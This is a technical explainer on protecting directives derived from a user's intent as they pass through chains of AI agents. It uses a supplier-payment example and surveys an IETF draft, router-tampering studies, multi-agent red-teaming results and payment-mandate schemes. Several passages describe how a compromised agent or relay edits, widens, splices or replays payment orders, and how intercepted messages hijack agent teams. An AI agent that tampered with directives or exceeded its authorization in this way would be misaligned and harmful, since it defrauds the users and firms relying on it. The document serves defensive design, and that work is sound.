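# Protecting directives derived from a user's intent against tampering and substitution across several processing hops

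## Derived directives and how they are altered on the way

An intent-based system takes the outcome a person wants and the limits on it, then works out the steps. The idea comes from network management, where operators wanted to stop configuring devices one at a time, and builders of AI agents have since adopted it for general use. A person types a request, a program translates it into instructions that a machine can execute, and the instructions pass through several more agents and services before a bank, a database or a piece of equipment acts on them. Every program along the way can change what it passes on. Protecting the instructions means making sure the last program in the chain can tell whether they are still what the user allowed.

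Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, an Internet-Draft by Jiang, Li and two colleagues at Huawei (2026). It describes the threats to processing chains and the properties that a safe chain would need. By design, it defines no protocol or message format.

An Internet-Draft is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anybody can submit one. It lapses after six months unless its authors replace it, and the notice on every draft says it may be cited only as "work in progress". The IETF's document tracker lists this one as an individual draft, so no working group has adopted it and it represents no consensus beyond that of its authors. Jiang and colleagues dated version 03 to 22 June 2026. It expires on 24 December,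 and no version 04 seems to have appeared by October. Version 02, *Security Considerations for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), dated 3 June, described the main attacker simply as a malicious intermediary agent. Version 03 added compromised agents and specified that the intermediary is a node where an encrypted connection ends. The draft is useful as a list of problems, but its requirements are only as strong as the arguments for them.

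### Intents, directives and hops

Jiang and colleagues define an *intent* as a declarative statement of goals and outcomes that doesn't specify how to reach them. They aligned this definition with *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315) by Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022). Some RFCs are internet standards, but this one came from the IETF-affiliated Internet Research Task Force and has no formal standing in the IETF's standards process either.

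The examples from Clemm and colleagues draw a fairly clear line between intent and configuration. Telling a network to maximise its utilisation even if service quality drops somewhat, unless quality has fallen 20% or more below its historical mean, is intent because it names a goal and a limit, whereas telling it to set up a tunnel from A to B over a given path is configuration. Their "user" is a network operator or administrator. Jiang and colleagues let any person, application or agent state an intent, which includes people who have never had to define terms such as "this week" precisely.

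Software translates the intent into a *derived directive*, an artifact that a machine can execute or enforce, such as a set of allowed rules, a capability token or an authorization grant. A *hop* is one entity that receives a directive and forwards, rewrites or executes it. Jiang and colleagues often refer to the *authorization boundary* but don't include it in their list of definitions. In practice it has to mean the full set of operations, resources, amounts and times that the user's intent permits.

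Suppose a finance clerk types, "Pay this week's invoices from suppliers A, B and C, at most €5,000 in all, before 18:00." A planning agent turns this into a directive with fields for the payees, invoice period, maximum total and deadline. An invoice agent receives the directive, finds that €1,800 is owed to A, €1,450 to B and €900 to C, and derives a narrower directive listing these three payments, which total €4,150. A payment agent converts the list into payment orders and sends them to the bank's gateway. Everything the agents write along the way should stay within the boundary set by the clerk's limits on payees, invoice period, total and deadline.

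### How a directive goes wrong

The simplest attack is to edit a field. A compromised payment agent raises B's amount from €1,450 to €2,300. The three payments now total exactly €5,000, so a gateway that only compares the total with the limit pays them all. Changing B's account number works even better for a thief, because the amounts stay the same.

Substitution replaces the whole directive with another genuine one, such as a directive that the same planning agent issued for a different department and that names suppliers D and E. Checking the document for edits won't reveal the swap, because none of its fields have been changed.

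In the draft's scenario of directive tampering, an intermediary widens the limits by adding operations or enlarging the scope. The endpoint then does things that nobody authorized, such as changing account state or disabling safety rules. In the payment chain, the intermediary might raise the limit to €50,000, add a supplier or extend the deadline to midnight. Widening is harder to spot than an ordinary edit because some hops have to rewrite the directive. The invoice agent always produces a new document, and a reader who sees only that document cannot tell whether it allows more than the previous one.

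Splicing means presenting a valid derived directive with a parent other than the one it came from. Suppose the clerk also approved an equipment purchase that morning, with a limit of €40,000 and supplier A among the permitted payees. The payment agent presents the real €1,800 order for A's weekly invoice and attaches the equipment approval as its parent. Both documents are authentic, but the gateway books the payment against the €40,000 equipment limit, which leaves €1,800 of the weekly €5,000 available for other payments.

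Replay requires no forgery. The payment agent sends B's order at 16:00 and again, unchanged, at 17:30. If the gateway keeps no record of executed orders, B receives €2,900 and the day's total reaches €5,600, although each order was within bounds.

The first threat that Jiang and colleagues list, T1, covers both editing and substitution. An intermediary changes directives or conversation history while keeping them superficially coherent. Splicing and replay are not listed separately. T2 is privilege escalation. Many agent frameworks mix language models with ordinary code, and an agent can hide a command in a parameter, which the code then runs without any access check. For example, payment software might interpret a payment reference as an instruction.

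T3 and T4 can happen without an attacker. In T3, a constraint is lost between stages. Jiang and colleagues use the example of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building chains of agents, in which each agent receives the whole previous conversation by default. A developer can instead set an agent to receive only the last agent's response, which drops the earlier context. If the invoice agent outputs a bare list of three payments, a payment agent configured that way never receives the instruction "before 18:00". T4 is semantic drift, where successive agents reinterpret an ambiguous phrase until the action no longer matches the request. For example, "this week's invoices" could mean those dated, received or due this week. Cryptography is poorly suited to preventing T4 because every message can be intact. The remaining threats involve false monitoring data and requests of forged or unauthorized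 origin.

### Why encrypted connections do not settle it

Agents on different machines normally communicate over Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the traffic between two machines and lets the receiver detect any change made in transit. This protection ends at each agent that receives the message. The payment agent, for example, decrypts what the invoice agent sent, works on the plain text, and opens a separate encrypted connection to the bank. If it raises an amount in between, TLS does not detect the change on either connection. Jiang and colleagues therefore call T1 a node-level threat and conclude that the protection has to attach to the directive itself and pass through intermediaries unopened.

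The best evidence that such hops misbehave comes from third-party relays, or routers, which many developers use to reach several providers' language models through one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the prompt, the response and every tool input and output exist in plain text inside the router while it handles a request, and that the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) notes that users who let a relay read their messages have, in effect, also let it rewrite them. It proposes that the model provider sign the fields that lead to execution, so that a small local program can verify them before the agent acts.

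Outright tampering looks uncommon but real. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine of the 428 injected malicious code, 17 touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted key. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays with harmless coding and setup requests and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. Four of the relays returned tool calls that the request had disabled, but none did so when the researchers repeated the tests about two weeks later. Wu and colleagues warn against pooling their rates with those of other studies, because an attack that waits for credentials or a long session would not show up in single harmless requests. Neither study measured payment chains, and no comparable count seems to exist for them.

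Protection between agents is, if anything, weaker. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication, so a malicious instruction can pass for a legitimate task.

### An experiment with altered messages

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, measured what happens once altered messages get through. They gave multiple-choice science questions and programming problems to teams of three to six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another language model intercepted the messages addressed to one agent and sent that agent instructions of its own. It could not tamper with the other agents or their tools, and it had no information about how the team was organised. It tried either to make the team's final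 output contain a change specified in advance or to make the team refuse the task.

Attack success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3% across two agent frameworks and four ways of connecting the agents. Teams arranged in a line, where each agent receives messages only from the one before it, were the most vulnerable overall, with success rates of at least 77.4%. The payment example also uses this arrangement. When agents could discuss the answer among themselves, some objected to an obviously wrong one.

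He et al. also attacked two existing applications that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, where agents work in sequence with no monitoring step, the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, it failed every time when it targeted the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases against the two agents that took part in the coding. He et al. attribute the failed attacks to ChatDev's design, which fixes the goal and expected output of each phase. This suggests that a tightly specified directive may leave less room for tampering than free conversation does.

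Those teams had no protection on their messages, so the figures measure the damage after tampering, not how hard tampering is. They also come from an older model, GPT-4o. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with Google's newer Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to rebuild it from the published description, and they treat their absolute figures as only indicative. Undefended teams on the AutoGen framework failed every programming task in all four arrangements. On CAMEL, the other framework, success on multiple-choice questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8% depending on the arrangement.

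The ranking of arrangements changed when the experiment was repeated. On multiple-choice questions in AutoGen, the line was now the least affected, at 20.1%, against 83.7% for a team in which everyone talks to everyone. Relying on a particular arrangement of agents for safety would therefore be rash. Neither experiment used models of the same generation as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which the relays in Wu and colleagues' sample were selling, so the rate for current frontier models is unknown.

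### What each hop has to do

Jiang and colleagues sort hops by what they do to the directive. Their scheme relies on a *binding*, which cryptographically links a directive to something else, such as its parent, and breaks if either changes.

| Role | Handling of the directive | Check against the user's limits | In the payment chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Verifies the binding and forwards the directive unchanged | None | A proxy between the company and the bank |
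| Transforming hop | Validates the directive again, may narrow its authority but never widen it, and binds the result to what came before | Compares its own result with the limits | The invoice agent |
| Execution endpoint | Verifies the binding again and applies its local constraints | Mandatory, on the concrete action | The bank's gateway |

A hop's role depends on its behaviour and can change. A payment agent that passes orders on unchanged is a relay, but it becomes a transforming hop when it converts them into the bank's format.

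Hops that transform a directive cause most of the difficulty. If the planning agent seals its directive so that any change can be detected, the invoice agent's legitimate narrowing looks like tampering. If each hop instead replaces the old seal with its own, the bank learns only that the payment agent vouches for the order, and that agent may be the one stealing the money. Jiang and colleagues therefore want each new directive to link back to its predecessor, an approach they call chained custody.

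The user's limits also have to travel with the directive, because translation loses information. An order to pay €1,450 into a certain account does not include "this week" or the €5,000, and a gateway that has only the order cannot recover them. A *constraint envelope* is a machine-readable record of the limits, carried with the directive so that later hops can check the directive against it.

Of the draft's nine requirements, R1 and R2 state the goals. R1 requires a verifiable binding between the intent, the directives derived from it and the authorization boundary, so that the system can detect or prevent unauthorized expansion. R2, chain of custody, requires the system to protect derived directives against tampering and substitution as they pass between hops. A system can satisfy either requirement without the other. If the invoice agent writes €50,000 and every later hop delivers that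 figure faithfully, the system preserves chain of custody, but the directive exceeds the authorization boundary. If the payment agent redirects B's €1,450 to another account, and the boundary covers only suppliers and totals, the payment may appear to be within bounds even though the agent has tampered with the directive. Where to place the checks along the chain, how to stop callers from bypassing them (R5), and how to prove the request's origin and the user's consent (R8 and R9) are separate design questions.

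### Hashes, MACs, signatures and tokens

A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the digest, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Altering one digit of the €5,000 yields a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second directive that matches a given digest. But hashing involves no secret, so an agent that alters the amount can compute a new digest and send the two together, and the receiver will find that they match. Lun and colleagues build their defence on plain hashes and say that a digest alone authenticates nothing. They therefore send each message over five routes and accept it only when at least three deliver the same digest. This stopped every attack while the attacker held fewer than half the routes and none beyond that point. They acknowledge that this limit follows from the design. All the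 routes in their tests shared one backend, so they did not test whether real routes fail independently. Two programs that write the same fields in a different order also get different digests, so they must first agree on one exact sequence of bytes, a step known as canonicalization.

A *message authentication code* (MAC) solves this problem by adding a secret key that the planning agent and the bank share. The planning agent uses the key to compute a tag over the directive, and the bank recomputes the tag and compares the two. A payment agent without the key cannot produce a valid tag for €50,000. The weakness is that anyone who can check a MAC can also create one. If the payment agent has to verify the directive too, it needs the key, which also lets it forge directives.

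A *digital signature* separates the ability to sign from the ability to verify. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The planning agent signs with the private key, and the invoice agent, the payment agent and the bank all verify with the public key, which does not let them sign in the planning agent's name. Lun and colleagues concede that end-to-end signatures give strictly stronger guarantees than their own scheme, because a signature exposes tampering on a single route without a majority vote. They object to the upkeep, since somebody has to issue, store and replace private keys inside agent software that is prone to leaking what it holds. They recommend signatures where an organisation already runs such a key system.

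A *token* is a data object, protected by a signature or a MAC, that carries claims about identity, authority or state. For the clerk's request, it might contain the paying account, the three suppliers, the €5,000 limit and the 18:00 expiry, all signed by the planning agent. The bank can then detect a changed field, but it cannot detect a replay from the signature alone, because a copy of the token verifies as well as the original. The token therefore also needs a unique number or similar mark of freshness that the bank checks against its records. A valid signature shows only that the planning agent wrote €5,000, so the token still verifies if the agent misread the clerk's request or lied about it.

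## Recording and signing what the user allowed

To catch a planning agent that misreports the clerk's limit, a bank must compare the directive with a record of what the clerk approved. The comparison proves nothing if the planning agent could have written that record on its own. The record therefore has to be one that a program can check payments against, and the right party has to sign it.

### From a sentence to a constraint envelope

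The clerk wrote, "Pay this week's invoices from suppliers A, B and C, at most €5,000 in all, before 18:00." Suppose the clerk wrote this in Amsterdam on Friday 9 October 2026. A constraint envelope for the request might look like this.

| Field | Value | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Pay supplier invoices | May the agent pay part of an invoice? |
| Payees | A, B and C, with the account numbers in the company's records | What if an invoice shows a different account? |
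| Invoices | Dated 5 to 11 October | Does "this week's" mean dated, received or due this week? |
| Maximum total | 500,000 euro cents | Do bank fees count towards it? |
| Maximum per payment | None | May one supplier receive the whole €5,000? |
| Paying account | The company's current account | Did the clerk mean this account? |
| Deadline | 9 October 2026, 18:00, UTC+2 | Must the bank receive the order by then, or complete the payment? |
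| Uses | One payment per invoice | May the agent retry a payment that failed? |

Without the words "in all", a program could read €5,000 as a limit on each payment and let the three suppliers receive €15,000 between them. Fees can also push the total over the limit. If the invoices come to €4,990 and the bank charges €5 per transfer, €5,005 leaves the account.

A program has to fill every field, so it either asks the clerk or picks a default. The narrower reading is usually the safer default, which here means counting fees towards the limit. For "this week's invoices", none of the three readings in the table is simply narrower than the others, so the program should ask. In either case, the clerk needs to see the completed fields before anybody signs them, because later hops will enforce those fields.

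The envelope should contain the fields, for checking payments, and a digest of the clerk's original sentence, for settling disputes. If the clerk later claims to have written €500, anyone who kept the sentence can hash it again and show that it matches the signed digest. Sending only the digest would be much less work, but when the bank receives an order for €1,450 to a certain account, it can't calculate from 32 bytes whether the sentence allowed that order. Sending the sentence as well would help little, because the bank would need a language model to decide whether the payment fits, and its model could misread the request just as the planning agent's might have.

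### Two equal records with different hashes

Most web software writes such fields in JSON, a text format for named values, and JSON permits many spellings of one record. These two objects are equal:

```
{"currency":"EUR","max_total":500000}
{"max_total": 500000, "currency": "EUR"}
```

A program reads the same currency and limit from both texts, but the texts hash differently, so a signature over the first fails on the second. An honest agent that reads the envelope and writes it out again can therefore break the signature without changing the envelope's meaning.

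Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020) address this in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme* (RFC 8785). Before hashing, each program removes the white space between elements, sorts the names inside every object, writes numbers in one prescribed form and encodes the result as UTF-8. Both objects above are then written as in the first line.

This makes the spelling uniform but leaves some differences that the clerk wouldn't care about. Lists keep their order, so the payees "A, B, C" and "C, B, A" still give different digests. The number 5000.00 becomes 5000, but the quoted string "5000.00" doesn't change. Envelope designers have to add their own rules, such as sorting the payees and writing all amounts as whole cents.

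RFC 8785 also excludes objects that repeat a name. If an envelope contained "max_total" twice, first with €5,000 and then with €50,000, some parsers would keep the first value and others the last, so two programs could verify the same signature but enforce different limits.

The alternative is to sign one exact string and have every hop pass it on unchanged. JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common token format on the web, work this way, as does Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a scheme for purchases that AI agents make on a person's behalf. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes identifying a purchase by a hash of the encoded string that the merchant signed, so the parties don't have to agree on a canonical form of its contents. Each hop does have to keep the original string, because a program that decodes the purchase and encodes it again may produce a string with a different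 hash.

### Who holds the signing key

Three parties could plausibly sign the clerk's envelope, and an attacker who takes over one of them gains something different in each case.

| Signer | What a valid signature shows | What a compromise allows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | Someone able to use the device's key approved these fields | False envelopes in one person's name |
| An authorization server, which logs people in and issues tokens | The server recognised this person and issued these limits | False envelopes in the name of every user of the server |
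| The intent-processing service, here the planning agent | The service wrote these fields | False envelopes for everyone whose requests it handles, including people who requested nothing |

The planning agent is the worst choice of signer, even without an attacker, because its misreadings of the user's intent would carry a valid signature. Signing on the device limits the damage most, but malware that controls the screen can still display €5,000 and submit €50,000 to be signed. A company may want two signatures, one from the device to show that the clerk approved the payment and one from the server to show that the clerk was entitled to approve it.

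AP2 defines a *Trusted Surface*, the component that shows users what they are about to authorize and obtains their consent before anything is signed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this component to run on deterministic code, without a language model. The shopping agent drafts the text but does not control how the Trusted Surface displays it.

The signing key may still not be the user's. AP2's *Agent Authorization* permits two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential in advance, and the Trusted Surface signs with that credential's key. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, and the signature gives only the company's word that it asked the user. The second arrangement needs no credential, but every merchant and payment firm has to decide which agent providers to trust, and a thief who steals a provider's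 key can authorize purchases for all its customers. AP2 therefore requires the provider to prevent the agent from accessing the key or using it without the Trusted Surface.

### Showing where the request came from

A valid signature on the fields doesn't prove who made the request. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two threats. In the first, a malicious app on the clerk's laptop invents a request to pay supplier D and submits it as the clerk's. In the second, the sender is genuine but isn't authorized to make the request. It might be an app without permission to request payments, or an unattended process that starts a payment at night without the clerk's consent.

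Requirement R8, origin authentication, addresses forgery by requiring a verifiable binding between the intent and whoever produced it, so that the system can detect a false origin before accepting the request. R9 addresses unauthorized senders by requiring the system to check, before accepting the intent, whether the originator may request the service. For high-impact or irreversible actions, the system must also obtain and verify the user's explicit consent before accepting the intent.

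Jiang and colleagues want both checks done where the request first enters the system. There, the laptop can detect which app sent the request, whether that app was in the foreground and whether the clerk was present to confirm. No later hop can reconstruct those facts once the request has crossed the network. The laptop therefore writes an *admission assertion*, a record of the verified origin and of the decision to admit the request, and the bank verifies it again before paying. The clerk's assertion might record that the accounting app sent the request from the foreground at 15:12 and that the clerk confirmed it with a fingerprint.

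Whatever format the assertion takes, it should include a hash of the envelope. Otherwise, a thief could attach the clerk's genuine confirmation to a different set of limits.

Jiang and colleagues point out that in some systems the agent starts the approval step and the receiver doesn't insist on it. A compromised agent can then skip it. The bank avoids this by refusing any payment above a certain risk that arrives without an assertion.

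### Payment mandates

Payment companies have gone furthest in turning these ideas into formats. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups are continuing to standardise it. Version 0.2 assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or document overrides a model's instructions, and it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker.

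A *mandate* in AP2 is a signed record of what the user authorized. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers the goods. The Payment Mandate goes to the payment firms and covers the amount, the payee and the card or account. Either can be *closed*, meaning bound to one transaction, or *open*, meaning it contains limits for a transaction that doesn't exist yet. Other accounts of AP2, such as PayPal's, use the names "cart mandate" when the user is present for the purchase and "intent mandate" when the user is absent.

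When the user is present, the shopping agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs the checkout. The Trusted Surface shows the checkout to the user, who authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The Trusted Surface then signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain the same hash of the merchant's checkout, so someone who steals the Payment Mandate can't use it for a different purchase.

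With the user absent, the signing happens in two stages:

1. The agent proposes limits, and the user reviews them on the Trusted Surface. The Trusted Surface signs open mandates that contain these limits and the agent's public key.
2. Later, the agent finds a purchase that it believes to be within the limits, obtains the merchant's signed checkout, and signs closed mandates with its own private key.

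The merchant and the payment firms receive the open and closed mandates together. They check that the agent's signature matches the public key in the open mandate, then test the purchase against every limit. A stolen open mandate is useless to anyone without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends giving the open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task.

Most of the clerk's envelope can be expressed in AP2's limits, though this is partly a thought experiment because AP2 began with card payments and lists real-time bank transfers as future work. The suppliers go into a list of allowed payees and the 18:00 deadline into the execution date. The €5,000 goes into "budget", which limits the cumulative amount and is meant to be used with another constraint that lets the agent reuse the mandate. AP2's "amount range" applies to each payment separately, so using it alone would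 again allow the €15,000 reading.

No standard constraint covers "this week's invoices". AP2 lets anyone define a new one by giving it a unique name, a schema and an evaluation procedure. A firm that doesn't recognise the constraint has to treat it as failed, and can then send the purchase back for the user's direct approval. This rule is inconvenient, but it prevents a participant with older software from ignoring a limit.

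AP2's schema makes the units of an amount easy to misread. It specifies the amount range in whole numbers of the currency's minor unit, so €5,000 is 500000, but the example beside it breaks that rule with a maximum of 100.50. The definition of the budget constraint accepts any number without stating the unit, and its example is 1000.00. If the planning agent writes 500000 to mean cents and the verifier reads it as euros, the signature will still verify because the number hasn't changed, but the clerk will have authorized €500,000 instead of €5,000.

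AP2 also forbids the shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This is meant to stop an agent from approving several purchases with one mandate, but it depends on the agent following the rule, and AP2 counts the agent as a potential attacker. The budget constraint is harder to evade because the party evaluating it has to keep its own running total.

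Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closely related. Mastercard developed it with Google and announced it on 5 March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). An April copy of the README for Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) lists it as draft 0.1. The scheme uses two or three layers of signatures. In the first layer, a credential provider signs a record that identifies the key on the user's device and is valid for about a year. The user signs the second layer with that key. This layer contains either the final purchase or a set of limits along with the agent's public key. If it contains limits, the agent signs a third layer containing the final values, and sends one half to the payment network and the other to the merchant.

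| Scheme and mode | What the user's side signs | What the agent signs | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | The final purchase and payment | Nothing | Optional expiry time |
| AP2, user absent | Limits and the agent's public key | The final purchase and payment | As short as the task allows |
| Verifiable Intent, immediate | The final purchase and payment | Nothing | About 15 minutes |
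| Verifiable Intent, autonomous | Limits and the agent's public key | The final purchase and payment, in two halves | 24 hours to 30 days for the limits, about 5 minutes for the agent's part |

Both schemes use the Selective Disclosure JWT. The signer replaces some fields with hashes, and the holder reveals only the fields that each recipient needs. Supplier A could confirm that it is on the clerk's list without learning that B and C are on it too. The format also supports key binding, which the IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026) describes as proof that the presenter possesses a key referenced in the credential. The agent's signature provides this proof in the absent-user modes.

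Mastercard describes the result as cryptographic evidence that an agent stayed within the scope its user delegated. That holds for amounts, payees and merchants, which a program can check at purchase, but Verifiable Intent treats product names, brands, colours and sizes as descriptive information. An agent can therefore buy the wrong size from an approved shop, within the price limit, and still produce a valid chain of signatures.

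### Tokens for a single rule

The idea of giving an untrusted intermediary only as much authority as one request needs is older than AI agents. *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) developed it for trigger-action platforms such as IFTTT, which run rules like "if the smoke alarm sounds, switch off the oven". To run these rules, a platform stores access tokens for all its users' devices and online accounts. Anyone who breaks into the platform can use those tokens for actions that no user's rule calls for.

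Fernandes and colleagues split the platform into a cloud service that runs the rules and a small client that sets them up. They assume the cloud service is hostile, and only the client's own user has to trust the client. For each rule, the client obtains a token that permits only that rule's action. If a rule turns the oven off when the smoke alarm sounds, the alarm's service signs a statement that the alarm sounded, and the oven's service verifies the statement before acting. A hijacked cloud service therefore can't turn the oven on, and can turn it off only after a real alarm.

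Narrow tokens would normally require a permission prompt for every new rule. To avoid this, the client holds a *transfer token* that it can exchange for rule-specific tokens but can't use to operate a device directly. Users see no more prompts than on existing platforms. The protection added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule's execution and reduced throughput by 2.5%.

These overheads suggest that checking a narrow grant takes little work once somebody has written it. Writing it was easy here because users of such platforms choose a trigger and an action from menus, so the rule is machine-readable from the start. The clerk's sentence would first have to be translated into such a rule, so the trusted client would have to include the translator, or at least show its output to the clerk for approval.

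### Declaring the intent before the agent starts

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, applies a similar restriction to agents driven by language models. An agent usually has more permissions than any one task requires. In Muruaga's design, software outside the model creates and signs an authorization envelope when the session begins. The envelope contains the agent's general permissions, its budgets and an *intent specification*, which includes:

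- a statement of the objective
- patterns for the resources the agent may touch
- the permitted sequences of actions
- prohibitions that override everything else
- optionally, a map of which type of action may touch which resource.

The person or system that starts the session declares all this in advance. The model can't infer it later or edit it. For the clerk, the specification might let the agent read invoices from A, B and C and create payments to their accounts, but prohibit any change to the supplier records.

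Muruaga proves that such a specification can only take permissions away. Write *R*<sub>S</sub> and *A*<sub>S</sub> for the resources and action types in the agent's general permissions, and *R*<sub>Ψ</sub> and *A*<sub>Ψ</sub> for those in the intent specification Ψ. When the software creates the envelope, it enforces

*R*<sub>Ψ</sub> ⊆ *R*<sub>S</sub> and *A*<sub>Ψ</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>S</sub>.

It follows that for every action *a*,

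Admit<sub>Ψ</sub>(*a*) ⇒ Admit<sub>S</sub>(*a*).

An action that passes the intent check uses a resource in *R*<sub>Ψ</sub> and has a type in *A*<sub>Ψ</sub>, both of which the general permissions already include. A careless specification therefore can't give the agent access to a new resource, though it can block legitimate work.

The proposition covers single actions, and another part of the design departs from its spirit. Muruaga also bans certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential documents and then sending external email. An intent specification can lift such a ban by explicitly authorizing both actions. Someone who declares too broad an intent may therefore weaken the session's protection, although the model can't do so once the session has started. If a session has no intent specification, the system skips the intent check and relies on its other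 conditions.

Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. Some models are easier to trick than others, so the test assumed the trick had worked and inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. Across 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the system stopped all theft of data or money, mostly through its bans on combinations. Without the system, such theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases. The intent check accounted for most of the other gains. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding calendar entries or altering scheduled payments.

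Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, so the intent check had no basis for blocking it. The other four exploited a combination that nobody had thought to ban.

The lost usefulness is a bigger drawback than the computing time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved them. The share fell further in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0% with refusals and to 58.8% with approvals. The authorization check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of calls on an otherwise idle laptop, not counting network or model time.

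All the benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks alone. The program that parses tasks into intents also needed separate keywords for each AgentDojo domain, so results could be worse in a domain for which nobody has written keywords.

For the clerk, the main gap is that the system doesn't examine the parameters of a call. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks that did direct harm with a single permitted action still got through. A payment agent that inflates B's payment performs a permitted type of action on a permitted account, so Muruaga's intent check would let it pass. To catch the change, the bank would need to compare the order with a signed record of the amount on B's invoice.

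## Choosing between message authentication codes and digital signatures

Either a MAC or a digital signature would protect the record of B's invoice from outsiders. They differ in how much the bank must trust the other parties that check the record, and in what the bank can prove afterwards.

### Who can forge and who can prove

Suppose the planning agent, the invoice agent, the payment agent and the bank share one MAC key. The bank receives an order with a valid tag to pay B €2,300, although the invoice was for €1,450. The tag rules out anyone outside the group, but any of the four could have computed it, so the bank can't tell which agent changed the amount. It also can't prove to an auditor that it didn't change the amount itself.

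If each pair of parties has its own key, only two parties could have made any given tag, but four parties then need six keys. If the planning agent shares a key only with the bank, the payment agent can't forge a tag that the bank will accept. The two agents in between can't check that tag either, so the planning agent would have to attach a separate one for each of them. An auditor still couldn't tell whether the planning agent or the bank had made the bank's tag.

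If the invoice agent instead signs the list showing €1,450 and the payment agent signs the order for €2,300, an auditor with both public keys can see where the amount changed without trusting the bank. However, a signature identifies only a key. A thief who copies the payment agent's key can produce valid signatures, and the company may claim this happened. The strength of the bank's evidence therefore depends on the company's records of who could use the key and when.

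Cryptographers define security for MACs and digital signatures with the same kind of game, which *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) sets out formally. The attacker may request valid tags or signatures on any messages, and wins by producing a valid one for a new message. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning. In the MAC version the attacker doesn't have the key, so the definition doesn't cover forgery by the parties who share it.

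The table compares HMAC-SHA-256, the usual MAC built from SHA-256, with two signature schemes: Ed25519, which is widely used, and ML-DSA-44, which is newer and designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

| | HMAC-SHA-256 | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A holder of the shared key approved these exact bytes | The holder of the private key signed these exact bytes | As for Ed25519 |
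| Key distribution | A secret key for every party that checks | A public key for anyone, who must know that it is genuine | As for Ed25519 |
| Who can forge | Every party that can check | Only a holder of the private key | Only a holder of the private key |
| Value as evidence to a third party | Low, because whoever presents the tag could have made it | High, if the signer kept the private key safe | High, on the same condition |
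| Tag or signature | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Key for checking | Usually 32 bytes, secret | 32 bytes, public | 1,312 bytes, public |
| Processor cycles to create | About 6,500 | About 88,000 | About 333,000 |
| Processor cycles to check | About 6,500 | About 273,000 | About 118,000 |

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) reports the HMAC speed, 2.8 microseconds for a short message on a 2.33 GHz server. The Ed25519 speeds come from *High-speed high-security signatures* (Bernstein, Duif and colleagues, 2011), and the designers of Dilithium, the scheme behind ML-DSA, reported its speeds on a later Intel processor. The machines and code tuning differ too much to show whether ML-DSA or Ed25519 verifies faster, but those differences are too small to explain the gap between HMAC and the signatures. Even so, 333,000 cycles take about 0.13 milliseconds on a 2.5 GHz processor,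 which is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a language model.

Size is more of a problem. FIPS 204, a 2024 standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines three versions of ML-DSA. ML-DSA-44 is the smallest, and the largest has signatures of 4,627 bytes. If four hops each add a signature, the signatures take up 256 bytes with Ed25519 and 9,680 bytes with ML-DSA-44. Tokens often travel in the header of a web request, and the Apache web server by default rejects any header field longer than 8,190 bytes.

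The reason to accept that drawback is that a large enough quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from the public key, while it would weaken HMAC-SHA-256 much less. A machine built in ten years is no threat to a payment order that expires at 18:00 today. The bank's archive is more exposed, because a forger with such a machine could create backdated orders with valid signatures. The Internet-Draft *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026; version 01, September) requires programs to support Ed25519 and leaves ML-DSA optional.

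### Macaroons

A plain MAC has another drawback in processing chains, because an agent needs the key to narrow a directive, but the key also lets it widen the directive. Birgisson and colleagues addressed this with the *macaroon*, a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called *caveats*, but from which nobody can remove them.

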